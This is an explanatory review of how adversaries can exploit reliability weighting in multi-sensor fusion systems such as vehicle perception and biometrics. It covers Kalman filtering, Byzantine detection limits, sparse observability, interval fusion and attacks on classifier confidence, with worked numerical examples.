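# Attacks on single sensors in systems that weight each sensor by its reliability

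## How fusion systems decide which sensor to trust

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or decision. A self-driving car may merge data from cameras, radar and a laser scanner (lidar) into one picture of the road, and a wheeled robot may combine satellite positioning with a count of its wheel turns to work out where it is. The quality of each kind of sensor data, called a modality, changes with weather, distance and wear. Many systems therefore give each sensor a reliability weight, which is its share of influence on the result, and revise that weight as conditions change.

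An adversary can also target this mechanism. A single-modality attack alters what one sensor receives and leaves the others untouched. The damage depends on what that sensor reports and how much weight the fusion rule gives the report. The attack may pass false data through a sensor that keeps its weight, or make a good sensor appear unreliable so that the system relies more on a worse one. Either way, the system may miss an object (a misdetection), report one that is absent (a false alarm) or miscalculate its own position.

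### Why systems combine sensors, and at what stage

Systems combine sensors because each sensor has limits that software cannot remove. Radar measures distance well but direction less well, while a camera gives accurate direction but poor depth, so together they locate an object better than either does alone. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this complementarity and gives two other reasons to combine sensors. One is redundancy, where several sensors observe the same quantity and comparing them can expose a faulty reading. The other is cooperation, where sensors jointly recover something that none of them measures alone. For example, a single camera cannot distinguish a small near object from a large distant one, but a camera paired with a motion sensor can recover true scale. Cooperation does not provide the security check that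 redundancy does, because the sensors give no independent measurement of the quantity they produce together.

Systems also differ in when they merge sensor data. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of methods for vehicles, describes the common case, in which the system projects radar points onto the camera image and one network processes both together. Feature fusion, or mid fusion, runs each sensor's data through its own network and then merges the resulting features, which are lists of numbers that encode what the input contains. Late fusion, or decision fusion, processes each sensor's data separately to produce an answer and then merges the answers. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, explains that in cars this can mean pairing a box that the laser scanner's software has drawn around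 an object with a box from the camera's software when the two overlap enough.

The borders between these types are loose. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies a method that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders as late fusion. Under the definitions in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), that method would be feature fusion. The distinction that matters for an attack is whether each sensor's separate answer survives long enough to be compared with the others. Early fusion mixes altered data with unaltered data before any such answer exists. Late fusion keeps the answers separate, but a sensor that passes on only a yes or no discards most of what it measured.

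### Weighting measurements of the same quantity

The simplest weighting rule applies when two sensors measure one number. Let z₁ and z₂ be the measurements and σ₁² and σ₂² their error variances, a variance being the average squared error of a sensor whose errors average out to zero. Inverse-variance weighting sets

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

The fused estimate is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and its variance is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). Gammelli and colleagues derive this rule from Bayes' theorem for independent, normally distributed errors. Under those assumptions, the fused estimate has a smaller variance than the better sensor.

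Suppose a laser scanner and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead, with error variances of 1 and 4 square metres. The scanner gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the radar 0.2, and the fused variance is 0.8. If the scanner's variance rises to 16, its weight falls to 0.2, the radar's rises to 0.8, and the fused variance grows to 3.2.

Most machines measure continuously, and the standard tool for that is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates a running estimate with each new measurement. In one dimension, let x be the current estimate, P its variance, z the new measurement and R the variance of that measurement. The filter computes the gain

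K = P / (P + R),

moves the estimate to x + K(z − x) and lowers its variance to (1 − K)P. The gain is the weight of the new measurement. With P = 4 and R = 1 it is 0.8 and the new variance is 0.8. With R = 16 it is 0.2 and the new variance is 3.2. These are the numbers of the previous example, because the filter applies the same rule one measurement at a time.

A filter of this kind usually has an outlier test, which discards a measurement that lies too far from the current estimate. The test compares (z − x)² / (P + R) with a threshold. *Drift with Devil* (2020), a study of vehicle positioning, gives 3.841 as the usual value and notes that some systems partially use an outlier instead of discarding it. With P = 4 and R = 1, a measurement fails when it lies more than about 4.4 metres from the estimate. Current software sets a separate threshold for each sensor. In *FusionCore* (2026), an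 open-source filter for robots, the threshold for a three-dimensional satellite position is 16.27, and a sudden jump of 500 metres scores 60,505. The test rejects errors of that size, but a measurement with an error small enough to stay within the threshold is accepted and given its full weight in the estimate.

R may be fixed in advance, or the system may adjust it. Gammelli and colleagues describe a feedback rule that raises R for a sensor whose recent measurements repeatedly score high on the outlier test, which lowers its gain. Such a rule measures disagreement with the running estimate, which reflects true error only indirectly. If the estimate is already wrong, the accurate sensors are the ones that disagree with it, so the rule can lower their gain and let a false satellite signal take over the position estimate.

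Weighting sensors by reliability also assumes that their errors are independent. Sensors on the same vehicle share vibration, timing and sometimes a map, so their errors can be correlated. Fusion that ignores this correlation produces a variance that is too small. When the correlation is unknown, the same textbook recommends covariance intersection, a formula that gives a somewhat less precise estimate but a variance that does not understate the error.

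### Weighting yes/no reports and scores

Many tasks ask whether something is there. If each sensor k sends only a yes or a no, the best rule under certain conditions is the Chair–Varshney rule, which adds up logarithms:

Λ = Σ ln(qₖ₁ / qₖ₀) over the sensors that report yes, plus Σ ln((1 − qₖ₁) / (1 − qₖ₀)) over those that report no.

Here qₖ₁ is the probability that sensor k reports yes when the object is present, qₖ₀ is the probability that it reports yes when the object is absent, and ln is the natural logarithm. The system announces a detection when Λ reaches a threshold λ. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes the rule as a weighted sum in which the most reliable sensors get the largest weights.

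Suppose a good sensor reports "yes" for 90 per cent of real objects and 10 per cent of empty scenes. A "yes" from it adds ln 9, or 2.20, to the total, and a "no" subtracts the same amount. A weak sensor with rates of 60 and 40 per cent adds or subtracts 0.41. With a threshold of zero, one "no" from the good sensor therefore outweighs a "yes" from each of five weak ones, which is correct as long as the rates hold. According to Abdelkader and colleagues, a report that is equally likely with and without the object carries no evidence, so a sensor stuck on "no" should have zero weight. The rule cannot detect that a sensor is stuck. It needs each sensor's performance as an input, along with the prior probabilities and the costs of errors, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) stresses. If an attack makes the good sensor stick on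 "no" and the formula still uses its old rates, each of its reports still subtracts 2.20.

Sensors can also report a score between 0 and 1, and a simple late-fusion rule takes the weighted average. Suppose a system raises an alarm at 0.5 or above, and a pedestrian is present. The camera gives a score of 0.9 and the radar, which picks up pedestrians poorly, gives 0.3. With weights of 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar, the fused score is 0.78 and the system detects the pedestrian. If the weights are swapped, the score is 0.42 and the system misses the pedestrian. On an empty road, the camera might give 0.1 and the radar 0.7 because it picks up a metal fixture. The original weights then yield 0.22 and no alarm, while the swapped weights yield 0.58 and a false alarm.

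The scores stay fixed here to isolate the effect of the weights. In practice, whatever made the system distrust the camera would probably change the camera's score too. Still, the radar data are the same before and after the swap, so an adversary who can reach only the camera can cause an error whose immediate source is the radar.

### Weights that a network learns

Modern systems often leave the weighting to a neural network. A learned gate computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the incoming data and merges two sets of features, f₁ and f₂, as g·f₁ + (1 − g)·f₂. Some camera-radar systems use such a gate to combine radar depth with image features. HydraFusion goes further and chooses between early, middle and late fusion based on the driving scene. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, notes that HydraFusion depends on reading that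 scene accurately. Every gate is vulnerable because it computes the weight from the same data whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

Designers can train the gate on damaged inputs. Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, corrupted training inputs by known amounts and trained a network to predict those amounts. For two modalities, their weights follow the inverse-variance formula, scaled by a constant, with the square of the predicted noise level in place of the variance. On CREMA-D, a set of video clips for recognising emotions, accuracy was 72.64 per cent with the learned weights and 67.69 per cent with equal weights when half of the sound and a tenth of the picture were blanked out. But when 30 per cent of the sound and 70 per cent of the picture were missing, equal weights did slightly better, with 63.68 per cent against 62.93.

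Evidential fusion takes another route and has each modality state how little it has to go on. Ordinary classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns outputs into probabilities adding up to one, and these are often high even when the answer is wrong. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, replace it with non-negative amounts of evidence. If eₖ is the evidence for class k and K is now the number of classes (no relation to the Kalman gain), then S is the sum of all eₖ plus K. The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ/S, and the uncertainty is

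u = K / S.

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. With three classes, evidence of 40, 1 and 1 gives S = 45, a belief of 0.89 in the leading class and an uncertainty of 0.07. When there is almost no evidence for any class, the uncertainty is close to 1.

To merge two modalities, labelled a and b, the method uses a reduced form of Dempster's rule:

bₖ = (bₖᵃbₖᵇ + bₖᵃuᵇ + bₖᵇuᵃ) / (1 − C) and u = uᵃuᵇ / (1 − C),

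where C, the conflict, adds up the products of beliefs in different classes. If one modality is uncertain and the other is not, the confident one decides the result. That is the intended behaviour, and for a blurred image beside clear sound it is the right one. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, contrast it with fixed weights, which assume that the quality of each modality is the same for every sample.

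The rule handles contradiction less well. Suppose one modality has evidence of 40, 1 and 1 for three classes and the other has 1, 40 and 1, so that each is confident of a different class. The conflict is then 0.83. The rule gives a belief of 0.48 in each of the two rival classes and an uncertainty u of 0.03, which is lower than the 0.07 of either modality alone. The beliefs show the tie, but u reflects only the amount of evidence, so a system that checks only u would miss the conflict.

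### Noticed degradation, unnoticed degradation and false confidence

A sensor in a fusion system can go wrong in three ways. In noticed degradation, the sensor gets worse and the system lowers its weight accordingly. In unnoticed degradation, the sensor gets worse but keeps its weight. In false confidence, an altered sensor delivers wrong data, but the system rates the sensor at least as reliable as before.

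The table uses the laser scanner and radar from the earlier example to show the harm each case does. It assumes no outlier test. In the false-confidence rows, the scanner reads 4 metres too long with no added noise.

| State of the laser scanner | Its weight | Variance the system reports | Actual average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (variance 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noticed degradation (variance 16) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
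| Unnoticed degradation (variance 16) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| False confidence, rated as before | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| False confidence, rated better (variance 0.25) | 0.94 | 0.24 | 15.1 |

When the degradation goes unnoticed, fusion is worse than the radar alone, whose error is 4. The reported variance is the more serious problem, because a planning system that relies on it would keep too short a distance from the car ahead. An outlier test would not reliably help, since a gap of 4 metres between the two sensors scores 16/5 = 3.2, below the usual threshold of 3.841.

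Degradation that the system notices does less harm, but no weighting rule can restore the lost information. Without the scanner's information, the fused variance is four times what it was. A radar error of 5 metres, which used to shift the result by 1 metre, now shifts it by 4. Roheda, Krim and Riggan (2019), in *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion*, saw the same limit in field recordings of people and vehicles. They weighted each sensor by its accuracy in training multiplied by its estimated probability of being undamaged. With all sensors healthy, a ground-vibration sensor alone was right 93.62 per cent of the time, a camera 90.33 per cent and a microphone 68.71 per cent, while fusing all three gave 97.79 per cent. They then added random noise to the vibration sensor and the camera. Adapting the weights helped, but performance still dropped severely because the system now depended on the microphone.

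Real systems can detect a corrupted input only partially and still give it too much weight. Meng and Wei argue that earlier quality estimators leave considerable weight on badly corrupted inputs, and their own method can do the same. They trained it on blanked-out inputs and tested it on random noise, which was not part of its training. On the CREMA-D dataset, with heavy noise on the sound and milder noise on the picture, the fused system was right 36.36 per cent of the time. It was right 62.36 per cent of the time using only the picture, with the same noise, so the sound still had enough influence to do harm. On a second dataset, Kinetics-Sounds, fusion scored 47.30 per cent against 35.66 per cent for the picture alone, so even heavily damaged sound can be worth keeping. Neither test involved an adversary.

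### Accidental faults and deliberate ones

Most weighting rules come from work on accidental faults. A typical example in Gammelli and colleagues is rain on a camera. When the camera's measurements start to fail the outlier test, the system assigns them a higher variance and relies more on radar. The camera regains its weight when the rain stops. The rule suits rain well because rain makes the data visibly worse, it does not depend on what the fusion software is doing, and nobody adjusts it to keep the errors below the test's threshold.

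An adversary has none of these restraints and can aim the alteration at one particular wrong answer, keep it within the range that the system accepts, or time it for when the other sensors are weakest. Such attacks undermine the assumptions in the formulas, such as that errors average out to zero and that detection rates stay as measured. Good results under noise, fog or missing data are therefore weak evidence of safety from attack, and a defence against deception may not help in a storm.

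An attack's strength depends on what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and sorted them by criteria that included the sensor targeted, the goal, the attack surface and the attacker's knowledge. At one extreme, a white-box attacker has the complete model, including the fusion rule and its learned parameters; at the other, a black-box attacker sees at most the system's output. White-box tests give a fair idea of the worst case but can overstate the danger from an outsider who has to guess how the sensors are weighted.

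Attackers' power to alter data varies just as much. In experiments on recorded data, the researcher can change stored pixels or points exactly without affecting the other sensors. On a road, the attacker must use light, radio waves, sound or physical objects, at a distance and on a moving target, and several sensors may detect the same object at once. Khan and colleagues found that real-world testing was limited, and that most of the studies attacked one sensor in isolation and few examined the fusion itself. They regard the fusion logic as a new dependency because an adversary can target how it resolves conflicts between sensors. In a single-modality attack, all other sensors are assumed to work correctly, which is the mildest case in the theory that sets formal limits on how many bad sensors a system can tolerate.

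## What theory says about how many bad sensors can be tolerated

Theorists usually assume a more powerful adversary than a single-modality attack needs. In their models, the adversary controls a limited number of sensors, can make them report anything, and knows how the system works. The system's designer knows the limit but not which sensors are bad. Whether the system can still find the right answer depends mainly on how many other sensors measure the same thing.

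### Two sensors that disagree, and three

Suppose two noiseless sensors measure the distance to the car ahead, and the first reads 20 metres while the second reads 30. Either the car is 20 metres away and the adversary altered the second sensor, or it is 30 metres away and the adversary altered the first. Both explanations fit the readings, so no calculation on the readings can show which is true. Reliability weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give a fused distance of 22 metres, which is wrong under either explanation.

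If two sensors read 20 metres and a third reads 30, a majority vote gives 20, which is correct provided the adversary controls at most one of the three. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) open *Secure State Estimation* with this case, where the vote is exact because two honest sensors without noise always agree. Four sensors still tolerate only one bad one, because with two bad sensors, two may read 20 and two may read 30. Yang and Lv (2021) prove in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a system can recover a distance measured by N sensors, q of them bad, if and only if q is less than N/2. An adversary that controls at least half the sensors can split all N into two groups that support different distances, and either group could be the honest one.

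Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than correcting it. The disagreement between the two sensors that read 20 and 30 metres shows that something is wrong. Mishra and colleagues connect this to error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that a receiver can detect or repair errors. By their formula, a system with N noiseless sensors of one quantity can detect up to N − 1 altered readings but can correct them only if there are fewer than N/2. A system with two sensors can therefore raise an alarm but needs some other way to decide what to do next.

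### Sparse observability

Most systems estimate several quantities together, such as position and speed, which engineers collectively call the state. The state is observable from a group of sensors if their readings over some period, combined with the known laws of motion, determine it. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) calls a system s-sparse observable if the state stays observable after any s sensors are removed. Its central theorem concerns linear systems without noise, in which both the readings and the next state are weighted sums of the current state and known inputs. With up to s sensors attacked, the state can be recovered exactly if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

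The factor of two comes from the same ambiguity as before. Suppose two states both fit the readings, each on the assumption that the adversary altered at most s sensors. Together, the two assumptions cover at most 2s sensors, and all the others fit both states. If those others always determine the state, the two states must be the same and there is no ambiguity. If they don't, the adversary can make some of the 2s sensors fit one state and the rest fit the other.

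Having fewer than half of the sensors attacked is therefore necessary but not always enough. Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, any two of which determine the state, and an adversary who controls two. Two possible states produce the same reading on the first sensor but different readings on the other four. The adversary makes sensors 2 and 3 fit one state while sensors 4 and 5 fit the other. The first sensor fits both, so the system cannot tell which state is correct, even though three of its five sensors are not under attack.

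A vehicle with three sensors has the same problem. It moves in a straight line at constant speed and carries two position sensors and a wheel-speed sensor. Successive positions give its speed, but the speed sensor alone cannot give its position. If one position sensor always reads 10 metres too far, the speed readings are equally consistent with both position sensors, so they do not show which one is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that explains this failure. For a class of linear systems that includes this vehicle, tolerating s attacked sensors requires at least 2s + 1 sensors that can observe each independent part of the motion. The vehicle would therefore need a third position sensor to tolerate one attacked sensor.

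Mao and colleagues also prove that checking sparse observability is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large system. This matters less for a vehicle with few sensors, since a designer has to check only 210 combinations when two of ten sensors are attacked.

The theorem also assumes that the adversary controls the same sensors for the whole period. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, considers this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than the system needs to make an estimate. Yang and Lv don't need this assumption because their sensors all measure the same distance, so the system can compare them at each instant. According to the survey, the theory is well established for estimates computed from a stored batch of measurements. The survey lists noise and nonlinear systems as open problems for methods that update the estimate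 with each new measurement, which a moving vehicle needs.

### What changes when measurements are noisy

With noise, honest sensors disagree too, so a simple majority vote no longer works. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter for every group of sensors that would remain if the adversary controlled k of them. They accept a group whose readings stay consistent with its filter over a long period. They prove that the average squared error then comes as close as desired to the largest error that any such group would have if all its sensors were honest.

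No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the adversary could make its k sensors output zero and leave the system with only the others. So even with an ideal defence, performance degrades and the degradation is noticed. The guarantee covers the average error over a long period, so the error can still be large during the second in which a car has to brake.

Yang and Lv give a rule whose error never exceeds three times the largest noise at any instant, provided fewer than half of the sensors are bad. With at most q bad sensors out of N, the rule compares every group of N − q sensors and returns the average of the group whose readings lie closest to their own average. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the noise is at most 1 metre, and two honest sensors read 19 and 20.5. If the attacked sensor reads 200, the rule ignores it and returns 19.75. If it reads 21.5, it forms the closest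 pair with the sensor at 20.5, and the rule returns 21. This false reading is included because it is close to an honest one, which also limits the error it causes.

Such bounds hold only up to the permitted number of attacked sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, points out that a safety guarantee that depends on recovering the state therefore fails all at once, even though the accuracy of the state estimate may decline gradually as an attack grows.

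### Yes/no reports and the one-half limit

A similar limit applies when sensors report only whether an object is present. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) study a fusion centre, which collects the reports and makes the decision. They assume that all sensors have the same error rates and make independent errors. The fusion centre is given the fraction α of sensors that are adversarial, but not which ones they are. Once α reaches one half, the adversary can make the reports worthless, so the fusion centre can do no better than guess from how common the object is.

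The most damaging strategy below one half is to reverse every report. If honest sensors report "yes" at the earlier rates of 90 per cent with an object and 10 per cent without, reversed sensors have rates of 10 and 90 per cent. In an equal mixture, the chance that a given report is "yes" is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 with an object, and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 without one.

A "yes" is equally likely in both cases, so it provides no evidence and its weight in the Chair–Varshney rule is ln 1 = 0. If only 30 per cent of the sensors reverse their reports, the rates of "yes" in the two cases are 66 and 34 per cent. Each report then has a weight of 0.66, compared with 2.20 when no sensors reverse their reports, so the reports still provide some evidence, but the system needs many more of them.

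The limit depends on what the bad sensors do. If they always report "yes", the fusion centre still gets information from the honest sensors, so it is left with none only if every sensor is bad. If more than half of the sensors reverse every report, a fusion centre that accounts for this can use the opposite of the majority report. To hide the information completely, an adversary that controls more than half of the sensors must therefore reverse some of their reports but not all.

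"Half of the sensors are bad" can mean that each sensor is bad with probability one half, as in the calculation above, or that exactly half of them are bad. *Anonymous Heterogeneous Distributed Detection* (2018) treats these as separate problems with different error rates in large networks. The difference appears even with two sensors, one honest and one reversed. If an honest sensor reports "yes" 90 per cent of the time when the object is present and 20 per cent when it is absent, both sensors report "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when it is present and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 when it is absent, so the pair still carries a little information. An adversary who knows whether the object is present can remove that information by making the bad sensor behave as an honest one would in the opposite case.

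*Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) finds that when sensors can report more than two levels, a larger share of them must be bad to make the data useless.

The assumption of identical sensors is the hardest to apply to a vehicle. In the earlier example of the Chair–Varshney rule, one "no" from a good sensor outweighed "yes" from five weak ones. An adversary who controls only that good sensor has one sixth of the sensors and still decides the outcome. The one-half limit doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every sensor has equal influence.

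### Interval fusion

In another approach, each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2014) builds on Marzullo's rule for combining n ranges, of which a stated number f may be wrong. The fused range runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least n − f of the ranges.

Suppose a car ahead is 20 metres away. A laser scanner reports 19 to 21 metres, a radar 18 to 22 and a camera 17 to 23. With f = 1, the fused range runs from the smallest to the largest point that lies in at least two ranges, which gives 18 to 22. If an adversary shifts the laser scanner's range to 21.5 to 23.5, the fused range becomes 18 to 23, which is wider but still contains the true distance. With f = 0, the rule would take the overlap of all three ranges, 21.5 to 22, and exclude the true distance. If the scanner instead reported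 30 to 32 metres, the fused range with f = 1 would be 18 to 22, and the system would discard the scanner's range because it does not overlap the fused range.

The strength of the guarantee depends on f:

- If f is less than n/3, the fused range is no wider than some correct sensor's range.
- If f is less than n/2, it is no wider than some sensor's range, but that sensor may be a bad one.
- If f is n/2 or more, the fused range can be arbitrarily wide.

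Three sensors with one possible fault meet only the second condition, and meeting the first would take four sensors. Ivanov and colleagues also show that precise sensors are more valuable targets. Attacking the sensors with the widest ranges does not increase the worst-case width, while attacking those with the narrowest ranges can produce the largest worst-case width. Inverse-variance weighting gives the most influence to the same precise sensors.

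In interval fusion, an adversary cannot change a sensor's influence by making it look less reliable, because the manufacturer's specifications fix the width of each range. The drawback of a fixed width is that a camera in dense fog may report a range that no longer contains the true value. The camera then counts as one of the f faults the system can tolerate, even without an attack.

A system that accepts several possible answers can tolerate even more bad sensors. In *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023) compute a set of states that is certain to contain the true one, even if the adversary controls all sensors but one. The method needs known limits on the noise, a starting set that contains the true state, and enough honest sensors to observe the state. If two sensors, each accurate to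 1 metre when honest, read 20 and 30 metres, the set would be 19 to 21 or 29 to 31 metres. A cautious planner can act on the shorter distance. The method also drops any state that the system could not have reached since the previous step, so the adversary has to change its false readings gradually for them to have any effect.

### Modality preference

The limits on the number of bad sensors hold however much those sensors' readings are changed. For trained networks, researchers more often study how small a change can alter the decision. This depends on how much the network relies on the altered modality. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) analyses a common design in which a linear classifier combines features from two separate encoders.

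For the correct class and its closest rival, let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be the margins of the two modalities, meaning how clearly the features of each favour the correct class. The classifier multiplies these margins by factors c₁ and c₂ and adds a constant β, and the decision is correct while the sum is positive. Let τ₁ be the most that the first margin can change per unit of change in the input. A change of size r to the first modality can then lower the sum by at most c₁τ₁r, so the decision survives any change smaller than

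r₁ = (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁).

Suppose sound has c₁ = 3, ζ₁ = 1.8 and τ₁ = 2, the picture has c₂ = 1, ζ₂ = 0.6 and τ₂ = 1, and β is zero. The sum is 6. The decision is safe against changes of size up to 6/6 = 1 in the sound and up to 6/1 = 6 in the picture. If c₁ falls to 1 and nothing else changes, the safety margin rises to 1.2 for sound and falls to 2.4 for the picture.

Splitting the formula shows why leaning on one modality is risky:

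r₁ = ζ₁/τ₁ + (c₂ζ₂ + β)/(c₁τ₁).

The first term is the safety margin that sound would have alone. The second is the picture's contribution, which shrinks as the network relies more on sound. Yang and colleagues add that when one modality is sufficient, the network learns less from the other, so ζ₂ also stays small. If the picture favours the wrong class, however, the second term is negative, and relying more on sound makes the decision safer.

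The theory fits an experiment in the same paper. On Kinetics-Sounds, networks given ordinary training or one of three kinds of robust training were all more vulnerable to altered sound than to altered pictures. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) also finds large differences between modalities when it alters one at a time. Comparing the sizes of these changes requires care because changes to sound and changes to images have no common physical scale. The formula also gives only a lower bound, so a change above it may still fail.

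Other work extends the result to related designs. *SAGG* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for a change to one modality. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for late fusion that replaces the factors c₁ and c₂ with an explicit weight for each of two modalities. The derivation uses the same weights before and after the attack, so the bound does not cover attacks that change the weights along with the scores. Such attacks are possible in a system that recalculates its weights for every input.

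### Whether three modalities count as three sensors

The majority argument requires sensors that measure the same quantity. Yang and Lv assume this when they list an ultrasonic sensor, a laser scanner, a radar and a camera as possible sources of one distance. The assumption is reasonable for the distance to a car ahead, although a camera measures depth poorly, but it fails for many other tasks. For example, a microphone can pick up the siren of a vehicle that a building hides from the camera and radar. Those two sensors would not detect the vehicle even if the siren were real, so they cannot outvote the microphone when the siren is false.

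A sensor that gives only a rough measurement of the quantity contributes little more. Suppose a radar correctly reports a distance of 18 to 22 metres, an attacked camera reports 40 to 46, and a microphone can only place the car somewhere between 5 and 60 metres. Interval fusion with f = 1 returns 18 to 46 metres, because the microphone's range overlaps both of the others. The result contains the true distance, as the theory guarantees, but the microphone is too imprecise to show whether the radar or the camera is wrong. In practice this system has only two distance sensors, so it can detect the conflict but can't resolve it.

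Designers can create real three-way redundancy by installing several sensors for each important quantity. Yang and Lv suggest using several radars, or laser scanners with different wavelengths, and accept the cost for the sake of security. But similar sensors share weaknesses. The proposal works only if an attack reaches fewer than half of the sensors for a given quantity at any moment, so interference that affects two out of three radars exceeds the limit.

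## Experiments on whether reliability estimates survive an attack

Weighting a sensor by its reliability protects a system only if the reliability estimate falls when the sensor's data get worse. Many weighting rules compute that estimate from the sensor's own data, often from a classifier's confidence in its answer, so an adversary who alters the data may alter the estimate too. Most experiments on this question use a classifier with a single input, usually a photograph, and measure how an attack changes its confidence. They include no second sensor or fusion rule, so any conclusion about weights is an inference. Direct evidence requires attacking one input of a fusion system and recording both the system's answers and its stated uncertainty.

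### One faked trait in biometric systems

This problem appeared early in biometric systems, which check identity from traits such as a face or a fingerprint. Designers combined traits partly so that an impostor would have to fake all of them, which is necessary when a system requires every trait to match. When a system instead adds up the match scores, a high score on one trait can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a system averages a face score and a fingerprint score and accepts anyone who reaches 0.5. An impostor with a good fake fingerprint scores 0.95 on that trait and 0.2 with their own face. The average is 0.575, so the system lets them in.

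Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju studied fusion rules under the assumption that an impostor had already faked one trait, in *Robustness of Multimodal Biometric Fusion Methods Against Spoof Attacks* (2009). Evaluations of this kind often assumed that a fake scores exactly as well as the genuine trait, so evaluators didn't have to make any fakes. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues tested that assumption with actual fake faces and fingerprints in *Security Evaluation of Biometric Authentication Systems Under Real Spoofing Attacks* (2012). They confirmed that one faked trait can defeat a system that combines two, but found that assuming equal scores can be too pessimistic.

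Some systems also rated the quality of each sample, such as the sharpness of a fingerprint or the lighting of a face, and gave clearer samples more weight. This helps a genuine user with a smudged print but does not protect against a clear fake, because quality measures how readable a sample is, not where it came from. Weighting by quality can even help the impostor. If the face image in the example is dark and the weights shift to 0.8 for the fingerprint and 0.2 for the face, the fused score rises from 0.575 to 0.8. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju proposed fusion rules that consider how hard each trait is to fake, as well as its match score and quality.

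### Changing the confidence without changing the answer

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, showed that an attacker can make a classifier's confidence estimates unreliable without changing the class it predicts. They made small changes to the 50,000 photographs in a standard test set, ImageNet, that made five networks less confident in their correct predictions and more confident in their wrong ones. One of them, ResNet50, classified 76.01 per cent of the photographs correctly before and after the changes.

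The damage appears when a system acts only on its most confident answers. Averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 6.7–9.0 per cent to 29.8–45.7 per cent, depending on the network. The attacker in this test could not see inside the target network and worked from similar ones. When the attacker had full access to another of the five networks, EfficientNet, almost all of the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong. The attack requires the correct label of each photograph, which a real attacker may not have.

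Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, defined two attacks that don't require the label. An overconfidence attack lowers the stated uncertainty of an input, whether the answer is right or wrong, and an underconfidence attack raises it. They tested only the overconfidence attack. In one test, they gave networks trained on ten categories of image 600 images from those categories and 900 from others. Before the attack, uncertainty indicated fairly well which images were unfamiliar. After a strong enough attack on the unfamiliar images, a system that rejects its most uncertain inputs would have rejected the familiar ones first.

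*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) tested attacks that lower or raise a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a ResNet was right 88.1 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.916. The underconfidence attack lowered that average to 0.465, and the overconfidence attack raised it to 0.996. On photographs of German traffic signs, which are closer to what a vehicle's camera records, the attacks lowered average confidence from 0.980 to 0.591 or raised it to 0.998, while accuracy stayed at 97.2 per cent.

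Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For traffic signs that the network recognised with about 90 per cent confidence, a ten-point reduction took 12 trials on average and a ten-point increase took 99. Both kinds of change were harder to detect than ordinary attacks, which aim at a wrong class. One detector separated ordinary attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images perfectly, scoring 100 where 50 is chance. When the attacker had no access to the network's internals, the detector scored 70.5 on attacks that lowered confidence and 52.3 on attacks that raised it. When the attacker had access, the score for attacks that raised confidence was 94.2.

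Studies differ on which confidence estimates best withstand attack. Galil and El-Yaniv found that averaging the outputs of several networks made the estimate more resilient, and that larger groups did better. In the 2023 experiments of Ledda and colleagues, such groups were the least robust of the methods compared. The results may be compatible, since the first study measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and the second measured how far an attack could lower uncertainty. Neither result transfers directly to sensor fusion, because every network in these groups received the same altered image, whereas an attack on a single sensor leaves the other sensors' data intact.

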